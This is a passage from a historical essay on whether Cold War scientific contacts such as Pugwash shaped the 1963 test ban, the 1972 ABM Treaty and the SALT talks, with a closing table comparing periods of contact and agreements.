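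In February the Americans lowered their demand to seven inspections a year. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was reportedly willing to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would be safe. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, argued that three was too few because a country would have to save one or two until the end of the year to deter late cheating, which could leave only one for most of the year.

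As a rough illustration, suppose 50 events a year remain unexplained and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose sites at random would have a 28 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with three visits, 55 percent with seven and 69 percent with ten. Good intelligence about where to look would raise all three figures.

Inspectors who reached the site still had to find proof of an explosion deep underground. Scientists working on Vela, the American research programme on detecting tests, told Congress in March 1963 that inspection offered some chance of identifying a test, but they could not say how much. They had not yet tried their methods in a field exercise. So nobody could show that seven inspections were adequate and three were not. The American minimum depended at least as much on the Senate as on the technical evidence. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading supporter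 of a ban, told foreign delegates that a treaty with only three inspections would never pass.

### A treaty that needed no inspectors

The Western governments had already drafted an alternative. On 27 August 1962, a week before the Pugwash conference opened, they had presented two draft treaties in Geneva, one banning all tests and the other banning tests everywhere except underground. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had written most of the second draft that summer, and with minor changes it became the treaty of 1963.

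The limited draft contained no black boxes or inspectors because each country would rely on its own instruments. Aircraft could collect debris from explosions in the air without crossing the testing country's borders. But American officials admitted to a Senate subcommittee that they could not yet tell whether the Soviet Union was testing in deep space, and that they could not prove a test in a Soviet lake without visiting it. They accepted these gaps partly because they saw little reason to test in such places. They would not accept similar uncertainty underground, where a country could do useful weapons work.

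Khrushchev at first refused to sign a limited treaty unless underground tests also stopped while negotiations on them continued. He told Kennedy in September 1962 that without this condition, the public would think the nuclear arms race was ending while both countries went on improving their weapons underground. He had dropped the condition by July 1963, and his prediction proved correct.

By then the talks on inspection had failed, and the Soviet Union's increasingly bitter quarrel with China had made an agreement with the West look more attractive. The United States and the Soviet Union had also finished huge series of tests in 1962 and, in Jacobson and Stein's view, were running out of things to learn from explosions in the air. Kennedy made a conciliatory speech at American University in June and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere.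 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban a few weeks later. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the text ten days later. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to seek a complete ban first, but the Soviet side turned it down.

### How much of this was Pugwash's doing?

The black-box proposal is good evidence that ideas from a private conference could reach the top of the Soviet government. Khrushchev changed his position within three weeks, and the Cuban missile crisis cannot explain the change because it came a month later. American diplomats also suggested black boxes to Soviet colleagues in New York before the Geneva talks resumed in late November, but in his letter Khrushchev traced the idea to the conference.

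None of this got into the treaty. Pugwash changed what Khrushchev offered in the autumn of 1962, but the two governments failed to agree on that offer. Wiesner later praised his Soviet contacts for helping his efforts towards a test ban, yet his talk with Fedorov, which left the clearest trace in the negotiations, ended in a quarrel. The common claim that Pugwash laid the foundations of the 1963 treaty is too strong if it means that scientists' proposals shaped the text.

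Public alarm about fallout explains the treaty's content much better than its timing, since the treaty bans the tests that spread radioactive debris most widely. In November 1962 the UN General Assembly condemned all nuclear tests by 75 votes to none, while the major powers of both blocs abstained. But people had been protesting since 1954, nine years before the governments signed the treaty. The Cuban crisis explains more of the timing, because it frightened both leaders and made them more willing to seek better relations.

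British pressure kept the negotiations going when they might have lapsed. In April 1963 Macmillan persuaded a reluctant Washington to join him in a letter to Khrushchev offering to send senior envoys to Moscow, and the correspondence that followed led to the July talks. Goodby considers Macmillan the unsung hero of the treaty. He also admits to ADST that when he wanted Kennedy to hear one of his ideas, he gave it to the British Embassy, which passed it to Macmillan, who passed it to Kennedy, so some of the British pressure on Washington originated with an American official.

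### Could better contact have brought a complete ban?

The best argument that freer scientific contact could have produced a comprehensive test ban is that the two sides came close to agreeing on the number of inspections. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six, or even five, if the arrangements were good enough. Had Khrushchev known this in December, he could have asked his colleagues for five at the outset instead of having to seek a second concession. Seismologists might also have worked out together how many unexplained events a given number of black boxes would leave. Britain proposed a technical meeting on the subject that month, but Moscow insisted that the West accept the principle first.

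However, Wiesner could not have told Fedorov in October that five inspections would be enough, because the US government had not agreed to that number. Its position moved from 12 to seven in about four months, largely in response to the negotiations themselves. A clearer conversation would have given Khrushchev a number he was even less likely to accept. He also disliked the idea of foreign inspectors, and his negotiators would not discuss how inspections would work, which suggests that the number was not the only obstacle.

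The Senate might have rejected a complete ban even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on one. In February 1963, three influential Democratic senators told Kennedy that they could not approve the 1962 draft of a complete ban. The American military chiefs wanted to keep testing in every environment, and they supported the limited treaty only on conditions that included continued underground tests. The Senate approved the limited treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, but it would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted against it.

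## Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

The 1963 treaty put no limit on missiles, and the Soviet Union had already begun to install interceptors around Moscow. Some American scientists who had worked on the test ban turned to missile defence. Jerome Wiesner and Jack Ruina, both engineers at MIT, advised their government not to build it. They also tried to persuade Soviet colleagues, because an American system was hard to argue against while the Soviet Union was building one.

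### The argument against defending cities

Wiesner and Ruina thought that building missile defences would provoke an increase in offensive weapons, and the Moscow system did. According to *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025), the system had 64 interceptors, and the United States responded by developing missiles with several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its forces. Even if every interceptor had stopped a warhead, the United States could have made up the loss with 64 more, by putting three warheads instead of one on 32 missiles. But American planners did not know how large or how good the Soviet system would become, and they prepared for the worst.

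Defences could also make war more likely in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries each have 1,000 warheads and 300 interceptors that can stop one warhead each. If one country fires all its warheads at the other's cities, 700 get through. But if it fires first at the other's missiles and destroys 80 percent of them, its interceptors can stop all 200 warheads the victim has left. Without interceptors, those 200 would land, and attacking would be suicidal. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could therefore tempt a leader to strike first, and the opposing leader would know this.

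This reasoning assumes that safety depends on being able to retaliate. In the mid-1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. A general with that plan would have welcomed a defence that could intercept the American missiles that survived the strike.

### How it sounded in Moscow

William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch on 16 January 1964 that both countries could give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least 15 to 20 billion dollars. Nazarkin, a former Soviet negotiator, quotes Dobrynin's memoirs on the conversation in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. He recalls that the Soviet Union then held that defence was moral and offence immoral.

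Three years later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, put the same view more strongly. When the British foreign secretary asked him in London in February 1967 to consider a mutual halt to missile defences, Kosygin replied that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy than defensive ones. According to notes on the British record in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said nuclear war would be neutralised if all countries could perfect their defences.

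He also objected on practical grounds that money saved on defences would go into offensive weapons. The Soviet Union was making progress in missile defence, while the United States had a large lead in offensive missiles. A ban on defences alone would have stopped the competition in which Moscow was doing better and allowed the offensive one to continue.

But Kosygin also said that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other side's offence, and that he did not want to build ABM systems because they were very costly. So by February 1967 he knew the American argument and had his own reason to want limits. He did not say where he had learned the argument, which could have come from American diplomats, the American press or Soviet scientists who had been hearing it since 1964.

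### Millionshchikov's change of mind

Ruina proposed a ban on missile defences to the Soviet scientists in 1964, the year that Pugwash met in Udaipur, India. That June, the Doty–Millionshchikov group of American and Soviet scientists held its first meeting, off the record, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for about two weeks. The chemist Paul Doty ran the American side with money from the Ford Foundation, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured the Academy's cooperation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, lists missile defence among the subjects of the Cambridge meeting.

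The best evidence that an individual changed his mind concerns Millionshchikov. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista draws on the recollections of two Americans who met him before and after the informal talks of 1964. They found him deeply sceptical in January and more sympathetic later in the year. In *Arms control physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme and had signed the black-box proposal in 1962, also changed his mind. Von Hippel credits the two men with helping to persuade their government.

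In a 1980s letter described by von Hippel (2013), a committee of Soviet scientists gave American colleagues a similar account. They recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was counterproductive and also futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat it. The committee dated this to the late 1960s, not 1964.

Soviet scientists could also have found the argument in American journals, and a few people who never attended Pugwash did come to oppose missile defence by reading them. Evangelista suggests that they were unusually independent thinkers. American articles mostly discussed what was good for the United States, which was unlikely to persuade a loyal Soviet academician. In private talks, an American could explain why a limit would also suit Moscow, listen to objections and return with better answers at the next meeting.

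### McNamara at Glassboro

President Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. At lunch on 23 June, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied as if McNamara had mentioned only defences, and complained again about the "commercial approach" of one of McNamara's speeches. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said his country needed protection against American missiles, which Time's *Foreign Relations* called the standard answer.

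Johnson explained that afternoon that the American offer covered offensive weapons too. Two days later, according to the State Department record, Kosygin still said that it seemed to extend to "defensive systems only", and Johnson corrected him again. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary he probably wrote in 1968, Kosygin also insisted that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East came first. Kosygin may have misunderstood the offer, or pretended to because it was convenient.

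In August Dobrynin discussed the meeting over lunch in Moscow with an American, evidently Llewellyn Thompson, who was again ambassador there. In a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967), the American wrote that Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone. In Dobrynin's view, the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing in a private talk with him.

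Dobrynin also said that a diplomat could hardly debate this subject, because opponents of an agreement made technical arguments that he could not dispute. His companion took these opponents to be the Soviet military. If Dobrynin was right, Soviet officials who favoured limits needed allies with technical knowledge. Unlike McNamara, an academician could tell them whether the generals' claims about interceptors were true.

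### Three days in Moscow

The Doty–Millionshchikov group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Doty, Wiesner and Ruina attended, along with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. They had discussed the trip with American officials earlier that month. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the Americans in the group thought its most useful result would be to bring the Soviet government into official talks.

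The well-connected Soviet side included Artsimovich, Pyotr Kapitsa and Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer and deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the observers at the back of the room, including a senior officer of the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel.

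*U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American secretary's account from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, shows that the Americans had not yet won the argument. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, said everybody would welcome a defence that worked. He thought engineers would go on improving missiles whether or not the other side had defences, but conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built. Ruina described the "thin" system the United States was planning against a small Chinese attack. Shchukin replied that a defence too thin to upset the balance would be a cobweb that stopped nothing.

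Millionshchikov was cautious too. He recalled that when Ruina proposed banning defences in 1964, the Soviet side had not thought it necessary to analyse the idea. Memories of the destruction of the Second World War were too vivid, he said, for anyone to propose a ban to the Soviet public. He found the new American questions interesting, but said that if he took them to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not yet have the answers.

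These remarks fit badly with the story that he had been persuaded in 1964. However, he was speaking in front of generals and a KGB officer, and he may have sympathised privately with a ban while thinking it hopeless to recommend one. He also invited the Americans to discuss how to keep defences thin, which was very different from calling them moral.

The Soviet participants were most pleased to hear that the Americans would discuss offence and defence together. Shchukin and the historian Vladimir Khvostov both called this new, although McNamara and Johnson had told Kosygin the same thing three times in June. Either the Soviet leadership had not believed them, or nobody had told Shchukin, who helped run the Soviet weapons programme. In this case the scientists conveyed an official American position more successfully than the president had.

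The meeting ended with a list of eleven questions for further study. The first was whether the two countries could agree on limits to ABM systems. Millionshchikov said the group was not ready to send the questions to the governments.

### What reached the Soviet leaders

On 1 July 1968, six months after the Moscow meeting, the two governments announced that they would negotiate on strategic arms. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. The Doty–Millionshchikov group met again in Moscow on 30 October 1969, just before the talks opened. Once the talks began, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed extensive limits on missile defences, an idea that had deeply offended Kosygin in 1967.

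The order of events is consistent with Pugwash having had influence, and Evangelista gives some evidence of how the argument could have reached Soviet leaders. Soviet members of Pugwash knew people in the leadership and on the commission that handled arms control. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABM and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and their disagreement drew political leaders' attention. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, who would have discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists, later argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet missile forces.

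Nobody has found a document that shows a scientist persuading Brezhnev or Kosygin to limit missile defences. According to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of an interview from that year, the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. The Soviet government did come to defend limits in the language of strategic stability, the American idea that neither side should threaten the other's ability to retaliate, but it may have done so simply because this was the easiest way to talk to Americans.

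Evangelista shows that Millionshchikov, in his 1972 memorandum, credited Pugwash with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, SALT I and the 1963 test ban. At the Moscow meeting in 1967, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Vinogradov was thinking of the complete test ban, while Millionshchikov counted the partial ban of 1963 as a success. Even so, the participants seem to have become more confident of their influence once there were treaties they could credit to Pugwash.

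### Other reasons to give up missile defence

Soviet leaders may simply have concluded that their defences did not work. Existing projects had failed, and by 1972 the leadership was fairly pessimistic about the technology. If all its technical advisers shared that view, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty. Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and he could have signed this one without believing that defences were dangerous.

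If some advisers still thought a better system was possible, Soviet leaders needed a strong reason to give it up. The American argument about stability would then matter much more, because the other motives look too weak. The surviving evidence does not show whether this account or the other is right, and each seems about equally likely. Even if this account is right, Soviet leaders could have learned the argument from Foster, McNamara and American negotiators, so the chance that the treaty depended on scientific contact is probably somewhat below a half.

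That estimate may slightly understate the scientists' influence, since the Americans also argued that defences would fail, which could have added to Soviet pessimism. But Soviet engineers had their own test results and could interpret them without Wiesner's help.

Cost is a simpler explanation, and Kosygin mentioned it in 1967. But cost alone doesn't explain why he wanted a treaty, because the Soviet Union could have stopped building interceptors without one. A treaty made sense if Soviet leaders also worried that the United States would build a better system.

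They had grounds to worry. At the Moscow meeting, Artsimovich spoke at length and with passion about the Soviet need for American computers. Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, replied that supplying them would have military disadvantages for the United States, because an ABM system depended on advanced computers. The Soviet participants thus heard that their country was short of something missile defence required.

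But the American system was in political trouble. According to von Hippel, Richard Nixon made a supposed gap in missile defence a campaign issue in 1967, and Johnson gave in and approved a national system. The Army then planned to put interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. Each would carry a nuclear warhead of up to five megatons, and residents objected. Once voters were angry, Congress began to listen to scientists who said that an attacker could easily defeat the system.

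President Nixon replaced the plan in 1969 with Safeguard, a system meant mainly to protect missile fields. That August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop it, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew added his vote in Safeguard's favour. The close vote gave Nixon a reason to trade Safeguard away and Soviet leaders a reason to bargain, since they could not count on Congress to end the system.

American scientists clearly influenced this fight, and they did not need Soviet contacts to do so. Wiesner criticised missile defence in the American magazine *Look*, and limits on travel between the blocs could not have stopped him.

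### The Soviet change of mind and the terms of the treaty

Contact with American scientists probably made some senior Soviet scientists more willing to consider limits on missile defence, and may have helped change their government's position. These contacts explain much less of the treaty's content. After a year and a half of negotiation, the two governments agreed in May 1971 to work on a permanent ABM treaty together with some limits on offensive weapons. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, credits this and other agreements of the period to his private dealings with Dobrynin.

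The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one to protect its capital and the other to protect a missile field. The Moscow group had asked in 1967, with Kissinger present, whether to treat the defence of cities and missile sites separately. But the terms also fitted what the two countries were already building, since the Soviet system protected Moscow and Safeguard protected missiles. Negotiators could therefore have reached them without help from Pugwash.

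Pugwash seems to have had little or no influence on the agreement about offensive missiles, which may have mattered more than the ABM Treaty. The Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Neither country had been about to build a defence against a full attack by the other, so the ABM Treaty prevented few interceptors in its first years. It was more useful as a sign that both governments now accepted, at least outwardly, that a defence could be destabilising.

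The ABM Treaty is one of the most successful cases that supporters of Pugwash can cite, so it shows what private contact could do at its best rather than what a typical conference achieved. Its success depended on a few senior people with access to leaders, and on leaders who already had other reasons to agree. Soviet travel controls did not keep these people away from the Americans, and the 1967 meeting took place in Moscow anyway.

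Secrecy was a bigger obstacle at that meeting. The American weapons analyst George Rathjens asked about the Tallinn line, a Soviet defensive system that might have been meant to stop bombers, missiles or both. He said that without a clear answer, the United States would probably prepare for both. The Soviet speakers who followed him did not give a clear answer.

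## Soviet military secrecy toward its own negotiators in the SALT talks

The Soviet military hid facts about its weapons from the Foreign Ministry as well as from foreigners. When the SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, some Soviet negotiators knew very little about their own country's missiles. Freer travel for scientists would not have changed this, because the information was being withheld within the Soviet government.

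### What the ambassador did not know

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, said that he and his colleagues in the Foreign Ministry had not known their country's military doctrine and had learned about nuclear war from American sources. "We did not even know the names of our own weapons," he said, so they used the American names. He was speaking in May 1994 at a conference of former American and Soviet officials in the US state of Georgia, transcribed in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994).

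Dobrynin's main example was a bomber that the Americans called the Backfire and the Soviet military called the Tu-22M. He wrote "Backfire" even in his telegrams to Moscow because he didn't know the Soviet name. He never saw the aircraft, only a photograph of it in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, why diplomats involved in the talks could not visit a factory or an airfield to see what they were discussing. Gromyko said it was impossible because everything there was top secret.

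Dobrynin was better prepared than most diplomats, since he had trained as an aviation engineer. He also had friends on the General Staff, the body that planned Soviet military operations. When he was in Moscow, they sometimes told him what he needed to know and added, "Please don't tell anyone that I told you."

As a retired diplomat, Dobrynin had some reason to blame the generals for his ministry's rigid positions. He was also trying to amuse his audience, and he admitted at one point that he was exaggerating. But he made these remarks in front of Nikolai Detinov, a general who had helped prepare the Soviet positions. Dobrynin had also complained in 1967, long before he had a reputation to protect, that diplomats could not answer opponents' technical arguments. His testimony is therefore fairly good evidence of what the Foreign Ministry lacked, even if some details are embellished.

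### The Ogarkov story

According to a well-known anecdote, Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside early in the talks and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. Ogarkov said such information concerned only the military.

Writers usually trace the story to *Cold Dawn*, American journalist John Newhouse's 1973 history of the first SALT talks. Newhouse was not one of the negotiators, so his account is second-hand, and it comes from the American side. Dobrynin's testimony makes the story believable but doesn't confirm that the conversation took place.

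The setting also makes it plausible. At the opening session the chief US delegate, Gerard Smith, described American forces in detail. According to TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*, this candour probably took the Soviet delegates aback. If the Americans had then described Soviet forces as frankly, they would have told Soviet diplomats things that the General Staff had not.

### How Moscow made its positions

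The Politburo, the party leaders who ruled the country, had the final say on arms control. In 1969 it set up a commission, which officials called the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations. Savel'yev and Detinov (1995) described it from their own experience in *The Big Five*. Its members were senior figures from the party's Central Committee, the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB and the weapons industry. A working group of lower-ranking officials from the same bodies, known as "the Five", prepared the negotiating positions.

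The Foreign Ministry therefore had a seat at both levels but lacked the information to use it well. Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat who sat on the Five, knew a little more than Dobrynin, who thought Kornienko was still in a weak position. A general could say that a particular missile had to stay, or that one Soviet weapon should count as equal to five American ones. Dobrynin asked Detinov at the conference what argument he could have made in reply.

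Lambeth (1990) found in *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, a RAND Corporation study, that before Gorbachev the Defence Ministry and the General Staff had almost sole control of military doctrine and decisions about what forces the country needed. They also had considerable control over its negotiating positions. CNA, an American research organisation, observed in a 2024 study that the military's influence in Moscow depends partly on whether it can monopolise the relevant information.

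In Washington, diplomats could argue with the Pentagon about the numbers. According to the OSD Historical Office, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the disarmament agency assessed the options together on the Verification Panel, a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. But the White House also kept secrets from its own negotiators, who knew plenty about missiles but sometimes didn't know what their government was offering. Kissinger worked out the agreement of May 1971 with Dobrynin without telling Smith's delegation.

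### American figures and a missing definition

The talks relied largely on American estimates of Soviet forces. Dobrynin said the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own weapons, but waited for the Americans to give one and then accepted, rejected or slightly adjusted it. This helped the General Staff, since an officer who knew the true figure could learn from the American one how much American satellites had seen.

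The most serious gap in the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 was that it did not define a "heavy" missile. The agreement barred each country from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Americans cared about this because a larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads, and enough of them could threaten American missiles in their silos. But the Soviet delegation refused every definition of "heavy" the Americans offered. The American government declared on its own that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service, but this did not bind the Soviet Union, which had not agreed to it.

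The rule on silos was loose as well. The two governments agreed that neither would enlarge the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, without settling whether this applied to depth, diameter or both. For a cylinder the difference is large:

- 15 percent more depth adds 15 percent to the volume.
- 15 percent more diameter adds 32 percent (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32).
- 15 percent more of both adds 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52).

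The Soviet Union soon deployed the SS-19 in rebuilt silos. It was much larger than the missile it replaced, and many Americans felt cheated, although the agreement did not forbid the deployment.

SALT II closed both gaps. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* limits any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent of the original, regardless of how the silo is enlarged. It defines a missile as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light missile in service on the day of signature. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the equipment that releases them and any decoys. The treaty names the SS-19, which the Americans had hoped to rule out in 1972, as the heaviest light missile.

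The Soviet military had good reason to refuse a strict definition of a heavy missile in 1972. It was already developing the SS-19, which such a definition would have stopped, and the generals knew exactly how large the new missile would be. They would have had the same reason to refuse even if every diplomat in the delegation had seen the blueprints, so the lack of a definition can't simply be blamed on the diplomats' ignorance.

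### The numbers of 1979

The Soviet government did finally put its figures on paper in SALT II. These are the numbers that the two sides declared on 18 June 1979, the day of signature:

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – of these, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
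| – of these, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

By its own count, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 104 launchers or bombers to meet the treaty's first limit of 2,400, and another 150 to reach 2,250. The treaty also matched Soviet designations to American ones, such as RS-18 for the SS-19. Even RS-18 was a label for use in treaties and differed from the name Soviet designers used.

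The declaration shows that Dobrynin exaggerated when he said that the Soviet side never gave a figure during the talks. Not all the proposed limits were American, either. Detinov told the conference that Moscow itself had decided in 1977 to offer the reduction from 2,400 to 2,250.

The Soviet data had a limited effect because American satellites had already counted most of these weapons. According to the official commentary printed with the treaty, the United States did not need the Soviet figures for verification and did not rely on them. The figures were used to make sure that both governments were applying the same definitions. If one side listed 608 launchers in a category and the other had counted 650, they could find out why before either accused the other of cheating.

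Other terms in SALT II addressed problems that arose partly from secrecy towards foreigners, which better-informed Soviet diplomats would not have solved. Satellites could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, so the treaty counted every missile of a type as carrying several independently aimed warheads once either side had tested that type with them. The treaty also banned the Soviet SS-16, which shared parts with the shorter-range SS-20, because the Americans feared they could not tell the two apart once deployed.

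### A very good team

Dobrynin also gave the best argument against overstating the effects of this secrecy. He called the Soviet delegation in Geneva "a very good team" in which officers, diplomats and KGB men worked closely together, but said the same institutions did not work together at home. An American in Geneva could often get a technical answer from a Soviet officer, even when a Soviet diplomat could not have supplied it. The SALT I delegation also included Alexander Shchukin, who had debated missile defence with American scientists in Moscow in 1967.

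Soviet participants remembered the talks as fairly frank. Yuriy Lebedev, a military expert at SALT I and a delegate at SALT II, spoke of a basic trust between the two sides in an interview for WGBH's American television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986). A Soviet participant whom WGBH interviewed about SALT I said that both delegations had, unusually, discussed central national security problems candidly. He blamed the slow start on the subject, which his side had barely studied.

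The Soviet delegation also had more experience than the American one. General Edward Rowny, who represented the American military chiefs at SALT II, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that most of his Soviet counterparts had been at SALT I and stayed until the end, while most of the senior Americans changed every year or two. Even a Soviet diplomat with no access to secret files would have learned a good deal about Soviet missiles from listening to Americans describe them for several years.

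Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who headed the Soviet delegation, was more of an obstacle. He would not hold the informal, exploratory conversations that Smith wanted, and privately chose two of his staff to hold them with Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation. In the oral history interview *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), Garthoff said Semenov did this because he did not know the technical subjects well and could disown what a subordinate had said if a conversation went wrong. Only the first reason relates to secrecy. The arrangement seems to have worked, since Garthoff's conversations became an important part of the negotiation.

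Washington was responsible for some of the worst gaps in the agreements. In SALT I the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, but not on producing them. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so under the proposal the United States could have kept making and storing them while the Soviet Union could not even have developed one. An American delegate told WGBH that his delegation had asked to add a ban on production and the White House had refused. Senior Soviet officials later told him they thought their government would have accepted a ban on testing. Kissinger believed it would not have, but nobody made the offer that could have settled the question. The failure to ban MIRVs probably mattered more than the definition of a heavy missile, since large missiles became much more threatening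 once each could carry many warheads.

Rowny, who opposed SALT II, also blamed the White House for the treaty's terms. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he listed concessions he considered unnecessary, including allowing only the Soviet Union to have heavy missiles and not counting the Backfire bomber.

### Delay, weak terms or a veto

Secrecy probably slowed the talks somewhat. SALT II took more than six years, during which the Americans raised hundreds of technical points, and Soviet political leaders could not tell which of them mattered. Dobrynin recalled hearing a Soviet general insist that one point was very important and an American insist on another, and having no way to judge either. By the autumn of 1978 the leadership had begun to suspect that the Americans were inventing verification problems to extract concessions. An official who understood missile testing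 could have told them that some of the requests were genuine.

Most of the delay had other causes. Nazarkin notes that in SALT I the governments did not agree on what to limit first until May 1971. In March 1977 Moscow rejected Carter's proposal for deep cuts, partly because Brezhnev was angry about American support for Soviet dissidents. American officials also spent extra time on wording because SALT I had been so loose, and at the 1994 conference one of them cited the silo rule as an example. To that extent, the vagueness that suited the Soviet military in 1972 slowed both sides later.

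In the dispute over the Backfire bomber, ignorance is hard to separate from politics. Stephen Croker, who traced the dispute from 1974 to 1979, found that it also divided American officials and that a military question had become a political one. Dobrynin could have argued his government's case better if he had known the bomber's range, but the Americans would not have taken his word for it. The Backfire stayed outside the treaty's limits, but in June 1979 Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not increase its production of the bomber, and confirmed separately that it would build no more than 30 a year.

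The clearest effect of secrecy was to strengthen the military's position in Moscow. According to Dobrynin, Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, opposed giving up anything. Nobody in the Foreign Ministry could show that a particular weapon was dispensable. The military could in effect veto details, but it could not prevent an agreement, because Brezhnev wanted one and could overrule his generals.

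At the Vienna summit in 1979, Carter wanted the two defence ministers to meet. Dmitry Ustinov, Grechko's successor, refused, saying that talking to Americans was Gromyko's job, but Brezhnev pressed him until he went. Ustinov offered additional cuts in Soviet troops in Europe, got nothing in return from Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, and came back vowing never to negotiate with Americans again. Dobrynin thought it a mistake that senior officers stayed out of direct negotiations, because many of them were able and knew far more than the diplomats.

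### When civilians joined the argument

The military's monopoly weakened after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Eduard Shevardnadze, who replaced Gromyko, pushed the Foreign Ministry into defence questions. Scholars at the Academy of Sciences' institutes for the study of the United States and Canada and for world economics began to publish their own views on nuclear stability, arms control and the size of the armed forces. Lambeth writes that such analysts had flourished briefly under Khrushchev before Brezhnev's Politburo and the military shut them out for nearly two decades. Gorbachev let them see selected military data and argue in public, though senior officers openly called them amateurs.

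These changes coincided with more ambitious agreements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons and let inspectors visit Soviet bases, which no Soviet government had accepted in SALT. Gorbachev's plan of January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons, which included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a small group on the General Staff. The treaty therefore does not prove that the civilians had broken the veto. The generals still had the data, but their leader now wanted much larger cuts.

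Lambeth was cautious about the civilians' influence even in 1990. Their ties to the leadership were mostly personal and depended on Gorbachev's favour. The Defence Ministry and the General Staff still worked out the technical details of policy, and he saw no sign that they were including the civilians in that work.

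## Whether agreements followed when contact tightened or loosened

From 1946 to 1954, scientists from the two blocs hardly ever met, and their governments signed no agreement to limit nuclear weapons. Contact peaked in the 1970s, when the governments signed several such agreements. Good relations could have produced both the contact and the agreements, so a comparison of periods has to account for what else changed.

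### Five periods

| Period | Scientific contact | Nuclear agreements | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–54 | Almost none | None | Stalin ruled until 1953. Neither side could count the other's weapons from outside. |
| 1955–68 | Visits resume; Pugwash (1957) and academy exchanges (1959) begin | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Khrushchev, then Brezhnev, leads the Soviet Union. American satellites photograph it from 1960. |
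| 1969–79 | Exchanges peak | ABM Treaty and SALT I (1972), 150-kiloton cap on tests (1974), SALT II (1979) | Nixon and Brezhnev want better relations. Satellites can count missile silos. |
| 1980–85 | The American academy suspends seminars; individual visits and closed talks continue | None | Soviet troops fight in Afghanistan. Reagan takes office. Three Soviet leaders die. |
| 1986–91 | Broad exchanges resume; American instruments stand near a Soviet test site | Intermediate-range missile treaty (1987), testing protocols (1990), START I (1991) | Gorbachev wants deep cuts. The Soviet economy declines. |

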